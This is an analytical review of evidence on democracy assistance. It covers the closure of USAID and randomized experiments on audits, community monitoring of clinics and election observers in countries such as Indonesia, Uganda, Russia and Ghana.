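Stephen Knack's *Does Foreign Aid Promote Democracy?* (2004) is the best-known null result. According to Finkel and colleagues, it compared roughly a hundred countries that had received aid since 1975 and found that total aid from rich countries had no effect on either Freedom House or Polity scores. Finkel and colleagues argue that total aid is the wrong thing to test, because it includes spending, such as on vaccination campaigns, that shouldn't be expected to produce fair elections. Consistent with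 Knack's result, they found no effect from aid given for purposes other than promoting democracy.

Later research has mostly supported the optimists. Kelemen and Knutsen cite a systematic review by Gisselquist and colleagues (2021), which covered 90 studies published between 1990 and March 2020 and concluded that democracy aid is more likely to help democracy than general development aid is. Kelemen and Knutsen also cite a 2022 study by Adea Gafuri, which found that the EU's democracy projects had a positive effect across 126 countries, and a study by Uberti and Jackson, which found that election support slightly improved the integrity of elections. This last result conflicts with what Steele and her co-authors found using American data, though both effects are small.

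Many of the ninety studies cover the same countries in the same decades, so they aren't ninety independent tests. Most also share the same selection bias, which adding studies won't cancel out. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the positive link is a fluke of one dataset, but it is much weaker evidence about whether aid or the donors' choices produced the link.

### Why country studies are gloomier

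Researchers who study one country at a time have tended to judge the aid more harshly, and Finkel and colleagues list several of them. Thomas Carothers wrote that aid can work when done well, but that a narrow political outlook and standard templates often undermined USAID. Larry Diamond thought the agency was too rigid, and too weak within the foreign policy establishment, to send help where a country most needed it. Others accused donors of caring more about stability than democracy.

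These verdicts and a small positive average can both be right. Someone interviewing judges in Cairo would not notice a gain of a fifth of a point, but would see that the president was still in office after the grants. The countries that attract attention also often have large aid budgets and strategic value to Washington, as with Egypt, Haiti and Russia, and extra money probably did least in those countries.

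Case studies are better at showing how a grant is supposed to lead to a freer country, which is the question statistics handle worst. An interviewer can find out whether a commission used its new software or whether a trained judge kept her job. The cross-country analysis did not find better voter registers, which gives the pessimists some support here. The evidence is too weak for a firm view, but it seems fair to trust the case studies more on how projects fail and the statistics more on the average size of the effect.

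### Aid to governments that were eroding democracy

*Democracy Assistance* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examines El Salvador, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia in detail. GAO chose these countries because their democracy scores had fallen while they received substantial American aid, so the four cases can't show whether democracy aid fails in general. They do show what happens to a project when the host government turns against its purpose.

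Between 2018 and 2023 the four countries had 117 American democracy awards worth $799 million. According to the officials in charge, 34 dealt mainly with democratic erosion, 31 dealt with it partly and 52 not at all. The share dealing mainly with erosion ranged from 16 of 27 awards in El Salvador to 1 of 40 in Georgia, where another 11 dealt with it partly.

In mid-2024 GAO held nine discussion groups with the officials who managed the aid and the organisations that carried it out. Eight of the nine ranked harassment of civic groups and journalists among their most serious problems. Participants described surveillance, surprise audits, arrests and threatening phone calls that led some staff to resign. Several groups also blamed American policy. Participants said that in one country the US government had paid for projects to counter the host government's undemocratic acts but declined to criticise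 those acts in public.

From 2021 to 2024, after some of these governments took steps that Washington considered antidemocratic, USAID and the State Department stopped or paused projects with state bodies and moved the money to civic groups, independent media or private firms. GAO examined 12 awards and found that none of the nine that directly benefited government bodies had a plan for what to do if that cooperation had to end. Senior USAID officials called one of these switches chaotic. In another country, USAID told a contractor to finish a five-year project a year early, then restored the final year's funding.

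An abrupt switch wastes money and goodwill, but GAO didn't measure whether it changed how any of these governments behaved. The public version of its findings doesn't identify which government did what because the State Department considered this sensitive. GAO recommended that contractors draw up a fallback plan when they design a project. The State Department neither agreed nor disagreed.

### The closure of USAID

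By the time GAO published, most of the work it had examined was over. An executive order of 20 January 2025 required agencies to pause new foreign development spending while they reviewed it. In March the administration told Congress that it would move some of USAID's functions to the State Department and end the rest. In May staff in USAID's democracy bureau told GAO that their priority was now to close the bureau, and in July the secretary of state announced that USAID had stopped providing foreign assistance.

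Past budgets suggest which areas the loss affected most. From 2018 to 2023, USAID and the State Department allocated about $14 billion to democracy assistance, $9 billion of it from USAID. USAID provided almost all the money for local government ($1.6 billion, against the State Department's $42 million), $1 billion for the civilian side of national administrations, and most of the funding for civic education and public participation. The State Department gave more than USAID to courts and justice systems, so that work had a better chance of surviving, at least in theory.

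Surveys of groups that lost grants can count redundancies, cancelled projects and closures, and show who has replaced the money, but they are a poor guide to the effect on democracy. Groups that have shut down can't answer, which hides the worst losses, while those hoping to attract new donors have a reason to describe their losses in strong terms. The surveys also leave out groups that never had American money and may be struggling for other reasons. Even with an accurate count of closures, we wouldn't know how many points a country's democracy score will lose.

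For that, researchers will need the scores themselves, and the estimates above imply that any change in a single country is likely to be very small. If a typical recipient loses $7 million a year, its score would fall by about a fifth of a point, based on the 2018 figures. The actual fall could be larger, since Kelemen and Knutsen's evidence suggests that governments may respond to sudden cuts with more repression, which a model of gradual changes in aid wouldn't capture.

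USAID's closure offers a better test of aid than most earlier changes in funding, because a decision in Washington cut the money nearly everywhere at once, whatever was happening in each recipient country. Researchers can compare countries that relied heavily on USAID with similar ones that didn't. But the comparison won't fully separate the effect of democracy aid from that of other aid, because the same administration also cut health and humanitarian aid, and the countries that depended most on one kind of American aid often depended on the others too.

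## What have randomized field experiments found?

Researchers who assign a programme at random don't have to guess what donors knew about the recipients. But their experiments test narrower questions than whether a country becomes more democratic, such as whether villagers demand better treatment once they know how badly their clinic performs. Officials have generally behaved better when someone with authority over them was checking their work. Giving citizens information or inviting them to meetings has usually changed much less, with a few important exceptions.

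Most of the experiments concern roads, clinics, schools and local elections. They matter for democracy assistance because donors' civil society and anti-corruption projects often depend on the same idea, that citizens who know more and can organise will hold officials to account.

### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were about to build gravel roads with money from a national programme. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Officials could steal some of it by billing for rocks that never arrived or wages that nobody received.

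To measure the theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material the roads contained. His team also checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid its workers. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported, allowing for the material that builders normally lose. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

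Olken tested two remedies. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project and read out its findings at a public meeting. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. In about two-thirds of the 608 villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and half of these villages also got anonymous comment forms. Olken randomized the audits and the invitations independently, so he could estimate the effect of each.

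In the villages that expected an audit, 19.2% of the money was missing, compared with 27.7% in the others. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. A gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if audits did nothing, and one of Olken's alternative calculations gave a fall of only 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. When he included smaller works that villages built alongside the roads, the fall was about 9 points and the evidence was stronger. His overall figure of eight points seems fair. The result is more striking because people often considered the agency's auditors corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomized evaluations.

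The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself, since missing spending fell by a similar amount whether the auditors came during construction or only after the road was finished. Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared, probably because officials had little reason to fear punishment. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were poor paperwork, which isn't proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. Voters were a more realistic threat than prosecutors, and where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6%.

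Some of the corruption may have changed form. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, a large increase given that only 30% of households had such work. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but didn't check for family ties. Researchers call it displacement when misconduct shifts to another place, time or method in response to monitoring. Olken acknowledges a more innocent explanation, which is that officials who expected an audit may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

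The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms clearly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, but materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. Villagers have a strong reason to notice when somebody steals their pay, but little reason to check materials when everyone shares the benefit. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which stopped village officials from steering them to their own supporters.

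Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found that invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They think villagers leave the checking to auditors when there are any. If they are right, citizens can do more than Olken's average across both groups implies, but the evidence is a later reanalysis of one experiment, and the claim needs a new trial.

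### Clinics in Uganda

The most encouraging evidence for pressure from citizens comes from Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*. They studied 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day, and randomly chose 25 for the programme. Local NGOs gave residents and staff a report card on the clinic's performance, held meetings with both groups, and helped them agree on a plan. After a year, deaths among under-fives were 33% lower around these clinics than around the others according to J-PAL, or 26% lower according to a later paper that Svensson co-wrote.

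That paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017), found that child mortality was still 23% lower after four years, with little further help from the NGOs. That is a large effect for a few meetings, but fifty clinics is a small sample for an event as rare as a child's death. The researchers calculated that their long-run trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in mortality. If the true fall was much smaller, 23% is probably an overestimate.

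They also tested a cheaper version at 25 other clinics, 13 of which held the meetings without the report cards. It had no detectable effect on health or the quality of care. At these meetings, communities mostly planned to ask for outside help, such as money and supplies from the government. Communities with report cards focused on problems that staff could fix themselves, such as absences, opening hours and waiting times.

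This suggests that people need information before they can challenge a clinic's staff. But the second trial was too small to detect a fall in mortality much smaller than 40%, so its null result is weak evidence on its own. The researchers found that the two programmes had different effects on several outcomes, including infant deaths, but they had not assigned clinics at random between the programmes, which began three years apart.

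In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) ran a much larger trial that copied the original programme as closely as possible. Their main analysis covers 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Another 189 centres received only parts of the programme. Facilitators presented report cards, helped residents and staff write plans, brought the two groups together to agree on a joint plan, and returned every six months.

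After 20 months, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. A gain of 0.07 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs in the previous three months. But residents did not monitor staff any more than before, use the clinics more or become healthier, and child mortality did not fall. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 0.07 standard deviations in monitoring, clinic use and general health.

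Under-five mortality in Uganda fell from 117 per 1,000 births when the first trial began in 2004 to 59 when the second began in 2014. Raffler and colleagues compare six trials of similar health programmes and find larger benefits where child mortality was higher.

| Country and year the programme began | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | More pressure from citizens? | More use of clinics? | Fewer child deaths? |
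|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |

(The Indian entry for child deaths is unclear because the article's text reports a reduction but its table shows none.) The pattern is plausible, since getting people to a clinic is more likely to save lives where few already go. The 2014 trial fits the pattern, because child deaths did fall in the areas where mortality had been highest. Still, six trials are too few to separate the effect of poor health from everything else that differed between these places.

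The column on pressure from citizens matters most for democracy assistance. Only one of the five trials that measured this pressure found an increase. In Sierra Leone, fewer children died but citizens didn't put more pressure on their clinics, so the programme apparently saved lives without making health workers more accountable to the public.

### Trials coordinated across countries

One experiment may give an unusual result because of where or when it took place. EGAP (Evidence in Governance and Politics), a research network, therefore organises groups of trials, called Metaketas, that test similar programmes in several countries. The teams in each group use shared measures and agree on an analysis plan before they see the data.

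*Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the first round, in which seven teams in six countries, including Benin, Brazil, Mexico and Uganda, planned to tell voters shortly before an election how their politicians had performed. The trial in India could not go ahead as planned. Across the others, the information had no overall effect on turnout or support for the incumbent, whether the news was better or worse than voters had expected.

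This evidence is more relevant to democracy than the clinic trials are, because voting is the main way citizens can remove a government. The null result is also more credible because the agreed plan prevented teams from choosing their measures after seeing the results.

A later round tested community policing in six countries, using measures such as meetings with residents, foot patrols and new ways to report problems. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) found that this did not increase trust in the police or reduce crime. Another round had a better result. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) found that communities in six countries used somewhat less of their shared resources, such as forests and water, when they began to monitor them. One plausible reason is that villagers who overuse a forest can change their own behaviour, whereas voters and patients need a politician or nurse to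 respond.

Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, tested whether outsiders could make village government more inclusive. They followed 236 villages in Sierra Leone, half of which received grants of about $100 per household and intensive help in running their own projects. To get the money, villages had to involve women and young people in decisions. The programme brought public facilities and more economic activity, but it had no lasting effect on how villages made other decisions or who took part. The researchers had written down in advance how they would analyse their many measures of village institutions. They showed that without this plan, they could have selected results to argue that the programme had either strengthened or weakened those institutions.

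### Why did so many programmes change so little?

Many programmes may have been too weak. In Raffler and colleagues' trial, fewer than 20% of households in the programme areas had heard of the meetings. But about 100 people attended the average community meeting, and the researchers argue that this should have been enough to put pressure on a handful of health workers. The trial can't settle whether the meetings reached too few people, because it didn't vary how many they reached.

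Other programmes may have told people things they already knew, didn't believe or couldn't use. In the first Metaketa, the information did little to change voters' opinions of their politicians, so we can't tell what voters would have done if it had. In the 2014 Uganda trial, too, residents in the programme areas knew no more about patients' rights than other people did. The report cards also covered other topics, but this result suggests that little of their information reached the average household. The trial is therefore better evidence that this method fails to inform people than that people don't act once informed.

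Information has worked better when it told people exactly what they were owed. *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues 2021) reviews several cases. In Indonesia, villagers who learned how much subsidised rice they were entitled to received 26% more subsidy. In Uganda, newspaper campaigns about school funds reduced the amount that went missing. But in India and Kenya, telling parents that their children's schools were poor did not improve the schools. A family that knows its rice ration can point to the missing kilos, while a parent who sees a child's low test score doesn't know whether to blame the teacher, the budget or the child. Raffler and colleagues make a similar point about clinics, where staff can say that the government never sent the drugs.

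Citizens may also lack the power to punish anyone. Ugandan patients can complain about a nurse, but they can't dismiss her. Several findings support this explanation:

- In the 2014 trial, the programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who can discipline staff, attended the meetings.
- Raffler and colleagues cite an experiment by Grossman and Michelitch (2018) in which Ugandan politicians worked harder after researchers publicised their performance, but only where elections were competitive.
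- In Kenya, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues report, pupils learned more after a programme trained parents to assess teachers and gave them a say in renewing the teachers' contracts.

Together with the larger effect of audits on Indonesian village heads who faced re-election, this makes a fairly good case that monitoring works better when someone can impose a penalty. But the experiments did not randomize which officials attended the Ugandan meetings, which constituencies were competitive or when villages held elections. In Kenya, parents received training and power together, so we can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would give some citizens information, some the power to impose penalties, some both and some neither.

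Too little data is the easiest explanation for a null result to check. The 2014 Uganda trial had enough data to rule out all but tiny average effects on most outcomes. The exception was how much pressure health workers felt, which the researchers measured at only 187 centres. So small samples can't explain all the null results from larger trials, but those results leave open whether a stronger programme, or one that gave citizens real power, would have worked.

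Organisers in Uganda later tried a different approach, which Bailey and Mujune (2022) describe in *Multi-level change strategies for health*. Nearly 400 community advocates from the areas around 98 health facilities took complaints to officials at several levels of government. Most of these campaigns were about absent health workers. They put pressure on people who could discipline staff, but the randomized trial covered only the earlier phase.

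### Experiments in countries that were becoming less democratic

Lwamba and colleagues' assessment, funded by the British government, is specifically about backsliding. They found 197 relevant studies and selected 64 in 13 countries of interest to Britain's foreign ministry, including India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Nigeria. Fifty-nine were impact evaluations, about 60% of them experiments, and five were qualitative studies.

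They collected 319 estimates and rated only three as having a low risk of bias and 196 as having a high risk. Many studies did not report how many participants dropped out, or whether the programme also affected people in the comparison group. They could pool results for 19 combinations of programme and outcome. Three of the pooled effects were statistically significant, all positive. If none of the programmes had worked, about one of the 19 would probably have been significant by chance, so three is only modest evidence that any of them worked.

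The statistically significant effects were also small. Training and other support for public officials, courts and security services improved attitudes to democracy by 0.07 standard deviations. This result depends largely on one study, in which researchers in India encouraged local politicians and officials to help slum residents get water connections.

Voter information and get-out-the-vote campaigns increased political engagement by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero. (The assessment's conclusion puts all three effects below 0.1, which doesn't match this figure.) The largest of the 14 estimates behind this average, 0.46, came from a project in Delhi and Lucknow that helped migrants obtain local voter cards through door-to-door visits. Practical help with paperwork may be more useful than a leaflet about a politician's record, which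 may partly explain why this average is more favourable than the first Metaketa's null result. Selective publication could be another reason, since the Metaketa teams had committed to publishing whatever they found.

The same kind of campaign raised public trust in government by 0.09 standard deviations, but that isn't obviously good for democracy. One of the three studies behind the figure found that leaflets and text messages increased voters' trust in Mozambique's electoral commission during the 2009 elections. Lwamba and colleagues list those elections among the disputed ones that damaged the credibility of democracy. Citizens who trust their government more may be less likely to stop it from weakening the courts or cheating at the polls.

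Addressing backsliding was a stated aim of the programme in only 14% of the studies, and 92% measured effects within six months of the programme's end, which is probably too soon to see institutions change. The assessment doesn't compare these programmes with similar ones elsewhere, so it doesn't show that programmes work worse in backsliding countries.

*How to Protect Democracy Abroad?*, a meta-analysis by Dworschak and Rauschenbach for DEval, pools experiments and similar studies on political participation and civil society. It compares results between democracies and autocracies, and between countries becoming more democratic and those becoming more autocratic. DEval's project entry, *How to foster and protect democracy abroad?*, still lists the work as ongoing, with completion due in 2026. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so the most relevant synthesis has no published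 estimates yet.

More pooling may not help if projects have vague aims. Leininger and von Schiller (2024), in *What works in democracy support?*, argue that democracy programmes often don't specify their goals, or how they expect to achieve them, well enough for evaluators to learn much.

### Do village experiments say anything about national power?

Only about 10% of the studies in the 3ie assessment evaluated a nationwide programme, while backsliding depends mostly on what national leaders do. Uganda's clinic programme, for example, could have met all its goals without making it any easier for voters to remove Yoweri Museveni, who has been president since 1986. Even in district council elections, the average winning margin was 38 percentage points a few years before the 2014 trial.

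Audits are even harder to transfer from a village to a presidency. They worked in Java because the auditors answered to a central government that had authority over the village head. Nobody has that authority over a president, who may also appoint the chief auditor. Courts, legislatures and electoral commissions are supposed to constrain a president, but a backsliding leader often attacks them first. Foreign governments can also act as a check, but they have much less authority over a president than Jakarta has over a village.

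In some of the experiments, officials resisted reforms that threatened their income or authority. Lwamba and colleagues describe a digital payment system that reduced theft from India's largest public works programme. Local officials lobbied against it, citing the fall in spending as evidence that it was harming the programme. In Rajasthan, police station chiefs disrupted reforms that would have taken decisions about transfers and duty rotas away from them. A president has far more ways to resist, so national reforms would probably meet at least as much obstruction.

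Village experiments are more informative about individual steps in a donor's plan. Many civil society grants are based on the assumption that information leads citizens to act and that officials then respond. Researchers have tested the first step in many places, and information often doesn't lead citizens to act, at least when it comes from leaflets and occasional meetings. Donors should therefore not assume that a national campaign using the same methods will mobilise people.

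But the failure may not carry over to a national crisis. The Ukrainians who protested in 2025 against the law weakening their anti-corruption agencies were responding to one visible act by a president, on a subject many of them already cared about. Asking villagers to spend an afternoon on their clinic's attendance record is very different. Researchers can't randomize national crises, but they can randomly assign election observers to polling stations.

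## Do election observers reduce fraud or move it?

Most experiments find less fraud at polling stations with observers. But parties and officials move some of it elsewhere, and few studies can show how much total fraud falls.

Governments that plan to cheat often invite observers anyway. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde 2011) argues that aid, investment and prestige went to countries that looked democratic, so honest governments invited observers to prove themselves and dishonest ones copied them. By 2006, foreign observers were attending more than 80% of the world's elections, including those of Vladimir Putin in Russia and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. A government that refuses observers now looks as if it has something to hide, so an invitation is weak evidence of its intentions.

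### What observers do

A typical mission starts with a few long-term observers, who follow voter registration, the campaign and the preparation of ballot papers. A larger group arrives for the vote. Its teams move around an assigned area and may make unannounced visits to ten to twenty polling stations in a day. At each one they fill in a questionnaire, recording, for example, whether the seal on the ballot box is intact and whether people can vote in secret. They also talk to the parties' witnesses, who stay all day. Some teams watch the count. Observers report the problems they see but normally have no power to stop them.

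Critics say that observers catch very little on such short visits. Hyde replies that a broken seal is obvious at once and that teams stay longer if something looks wrong. People have stuffed ballot boxes in front of foreign observers, so having observers present doesn't stop all fraud. Local civic groups also send observers, who can often cover more stations and stay longer.

Carothers, in *The Observers Observed*, an article from the 1990s, called observation the best-established and most visible kind of democracy aid.

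### Parallel vote counts

A parallel vote count is an independent tally from a random sample of polling stations. Observers watch officials count the ballots at each sampled station, then report the figures to their own headquarters, which estimates the national result.

Suppose a country has 10,000 polling stations of equal size and observers record the count at 1,000 of them. The president averages 47% at those stations, and his share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 points, so his share of all the ballots counted is almost certainly between 45% and 49%. If the electoral commission announces 53%, somebody has probably changed the totals after the stations finished counting.

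The method doesn't detect fraud that happens before the count. If officials put 50 false ballots in a box, observers will record them along with the real ones. The method also depends on observers getting into the sampled stations. If a government keeps them out of its worst stations, the estimate will look better than it should. Where the method works, it gives people evidence to act on, as exit polls and parallel counts did for protesters in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine.

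### How to estimate the fraud that observers prevent

Researchers measure fraud inside polling stations by comparing the ruling party's vote at stations with observers to its vote at stations without them, ideally after assigning the observers at random.

In another invented example, a president has 200 real votes and 50 false ones at each of 100 polling stations. Observers go to 20 randomly chosen stations, and the false votes at each of these fall to 20. The president's party may accept this loss or move some of the false votes to the other 80 stations.

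| Invented example | President's votes at each observed station | President's average at unobserved stations | Gap | Real fall in false votes across all stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party moves nothing | 220 | 250 | 30 | 600 |
| The party moves two-thirds of the lost votes | 220 | 255 | 35 | 200 |

A researcher who assumes that nothing moved will multiply the gap by the 20 observed stations. This correctly gives 600 in the first case, but it gives 700 in the second, where the real fall was only 200. Displacement therefore makes observers look more effective when they are achieving less. The error is larger still if the party moves the votes to the nearest stations and the researcher uses those for comparison. To avoid this, researchers need some districts with no observers.

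### Armenia and Moscow

Armenia's 2003 presidential election was the first major test. The election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) gave each of its observer teams a list of polling stations. The staff who wrote the lists knew little about the stations except their locations, so Hyde treats the assignment as if it were random. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian averaged 54.2% of the vote at stations without observers and 48.3% at stations with them.

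Teams visited 70% of the stations in the capital but only 26% in the region of Shirak, so the gap could partly reflect differences between places. But the gap was still 5.5 points after Hyde allowed for urban stations and stations near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory that Kocharian came from. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* suggests that the gap might instead be an indirect effect of the mission's presence rather than a sign of fraud. For example, opposition supporters might feel safer voting when foreigners are nearby. That seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the visits were short and unannounced, and observers saw widespread ballot stuffing elsewhere.

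Kocharian officially won 49.48%, which forced a runoff that he won easily. Hyde suggests that observers may have caused the runoff. They visited about 42% of stations, so a 5.9-point effect at each would have cost him roughly 2.5 points nationally, more than enough to deny him a majority. But this assumes his supporters didn't make up the loss elsewhere. If they did, he would have fallen short even without observers. The OSCE kept the lists of stations to be observed secret, which made it harder to move fraud on the day. Hyde also found that stations with observers in the first round gave Kocharian about 4 points less in the runoff even if no observers returned, perhaps because officials expected them back.

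Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections*, randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations in December 2011. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the ruling party, United Russia, officially won 46.6% in the city, but its share was 10.8 points lower where there were observers. The researchers treat this as a minimum estimate of fraud, since some fraud may have continued despite the observers.

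Displacement could have inflated this figure only slightly. Observers were at only 5% of stations, so if officials had moved every lost vote to the other 95%, United Russia's share there would have risen by about half a point. But officials could have made a change that small without anyone noticing, so the experiment is much better evidence of how much fraud there was than of whether observers reduced it.

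Fraud on this scale could have decided who controlled parliament. According to Princeton University's account, losing 5 points nationwide would have cost United Russia its majority. In *2011 Russian legislative elections*, Zakharov (2012), one of the Moscow researchers, cites Shpilkin's statistical estimate that fraud amounted to 12 million votes across Russia, or 18% of all votes cast.

*Election observer effects* reports another experiment at the same election, in which researchers randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities and found only small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote. There may have been less ballot stuffing in those cities than in Moscow, or officials there may have cared less about who was watching. They may also have relied on methods such as pressure from employers, which happens before voters reach the polling station. The Moscow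 figure is therefore a poor guide to what observers achieve across Russia, let alone in other countries.

### An incumbent who gained from observers

In Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, Hyde worked with the Carter Center, an American NGO that observes elections, to assign its teams to villages and urban neighbourhoods by a method close to a lottery. Few people expected serious fraud. President Megawati Sukarnoputri, who lost and left office peacefully, received about 6.5% more votes in the places assigned to teams than in the others. Her opponent's vote was about the same in both groups.

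Hyde's best explanation is that some polling stations closed early, before everyone had voted. Officials who thought the observers might come back kept theirs open longer, which gave Megawati's less motivated supporters time to vote. If so, observers made the election fairer for reasons unrelated to false ballots.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. Teams reached only about a fifth of the villages on their lists, so Hyde estimates that an actual visit raised Megawati's vote by 32%, or about 446 votes per village. But teams visited only one or two polling stations per village on average, and each station had roughly 300 voters (Indonesia had about 155 million voters and more than 500,000 stations). If the effect were limited to those stations, nearly every voter there would have had to be an extra Megawati supporter. Either officials at other stations in the village heard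 about the observers and changed their behaviour too, or much of the result is chance.

In the other experiments, researchers usually infer fraud from a gap in the ruling party's vote, but the Indonesian result shows that observers can change the vote for other reasons, in either direction. The inference is much safer in Armenia and Moscow, where there was plenty of separate evidence of fraud.

### Displacement in Ghana

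The best evidence on displacement comes from Ghana, where the two main parties are well organised and elections are close. Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), studied voter registration before the 2008 election, in which fewer than 50,000 votes decided the presidency. A party that wants to add false votes on election day first needs extra names on the register, because a station with more votes than registered voters attracts suspicion. Ghana's electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some were people replacing lost cards, but the parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

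The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups and randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly assigned observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas, the smaller units where people register. They could then compare areas with observers, nearby areas without them, and areas in constituencies where the experiment placed no observers.

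The voter register grew by about 26% on average between 2004 and 2008. In constituencies with observers, it grew about 3.5 percentage points less in the areas assigned observers than in the other areas. But each observed area within five kilometres of an area was associated with 2.7 points more growth in that area's register. Party agents had apparently driven people in vans from observed centres to the next registration centre.

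When the researchers ignored these neighbouring areas, they couldn't detect any effect of observers. This was partly because some displaced registrations ended up in other areas with observers, which hid the fall in registrations there. Displacement exaggerated the benefit of observers in the invented example, but it can also hide that benefit, depending on where the fraud goes.

Ichino and Schündeln think observers also discouraged false registration more generally in the constituencies they visited, but the evidence for this is weak. In their simplest model, the register grew only about one point less, on average, in constituencies with observers than in those without, and the margin of error easily includes zero. The experiment is strong evidence that parties moved registrations, but it leaves unclear how many they gave up.

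A second experiment, at Ghana's 2012 election, varied the share of polling stations with observers across 60 constituencies (Ofosu 2023). Researchers sampled 30% of the stations in each constituency and sent observers to 30%, 50% or 80% of that sample. Even the highest coverage therefore left about three-quarters of a constituency's stations without an observer from the experiment.

Asunka and colleagues (2019), in *Electoral fraud or violence*, found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. Where one party dominated, it used its local networks to move fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas, party activists instead moved violence to those stations, because violence takes less organisation than fraud.

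How much fraud moved is less clear. An earlier version of the study, *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, found that fraud was 75% more likely at unobserved stations near observed ones than at unobserved stations with no observers nearby. EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* reports that overvoting (more votes than registered voters) rose by only 13% at unobserved stations, even in districts with many observers. EGAP concludes that observers reduced fraud overall. Fraud even fell at unobserved stations in competitive districts, but the displacement was very large in party strongholds.

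EGAP's conclusion is probably right on average. But every constituency in the experiment had some observers, so researchers had to infer how much fraud there would have been without any. The result for strongholds also suggests that a national average could mislead. In a presidential election every vote counts equally, so a party that loses false votes in a contested district can replace them in a district it controls.

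### Photographed tallies in Afghanistan

Officials can also change the result after the polling stations close. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, staff posted each station's results on the outside wall and sent copies to provincial and national centres. For *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) photographed the posted sheets and compared them with the official figures published about a month later. The two should have matched, but they differed at 78% of the 346 stations the researchers could compare. In the most common pattern, somebody had added votes for some candidates and taken a smaller number from others.

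A parallel count estimates a total from a sample, whereas photographs can show which station's figures somebody changed. Callen and Long also tested whether the threat of photographs would deter fraud. On election day, their staff delivered letters to 238 of 471 polling centres, saying that researchers would photograph the results the next day. Candidates' agents damaged or stole election materials at 18.9% of centres without a letter and at 8.1% of centres with one. Votes for politically powerful candidates fell by about a quarter, from 21 to 15 at a typical station.

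There was no sign that fraud moved to other centres. Powerful candidates lost about seven more votes at a centre if another centre within a kilometre had received a letter. This is the opposite of what happened with registration in Ghana, where party agents could see which centre had an observer and go to another. The most likely reason for the difference is that Afghan officials had no list of the centres that researchers would photograph, so a letter to one manager could worry those nearby. Keeping the choice of stations secret for as long as possible, as the OSCE did in Armenia, would therefore help.

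Photographs have limits too. Callen and Long chose centres in provincial capitals with good security, while much of the country was at war, and they couldn't photograph torn-down sheets. They also couldn't detect false ballots added to the box before the count.

### Fraud that observers can't see

Governments can also switch to a different kind of fraud. Fredrik Sjoberg's *Autocratic Adaptation* (2014) studied webcams, which some governments have installed in polling stations to show that their elections are clean. He found signs that officials shifted away from fraud that cameras record well, such as ballot stuffing, and toward fraud that they don't, such as falsifying the count. The cameras still had some effect, but governments that install them know what they can film.

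Observers in polling stations can't check votes cast online. In Moscow's 2021 parliamentary vote, the Communist Party narrowly beat United Russia on paper ballots. Meduza's *Stop the steal, rock the vote* (2021) reports that United Russia then received about 450,000 more electronic votes than the Communists and finished 14 points ahead. Eight candidates endorsed by the mayor would have lost without the electronic votes. Online voters may have different opinions from paper voters, so the gap doesn't prove fraud, and Meduza doesn't show that observers drove the change. Riddle's *Political fixers* reports that at another Russian election, monitors near Moscow found improvised online voting sites, in shopping centres and offices, that admitted only people on a list.

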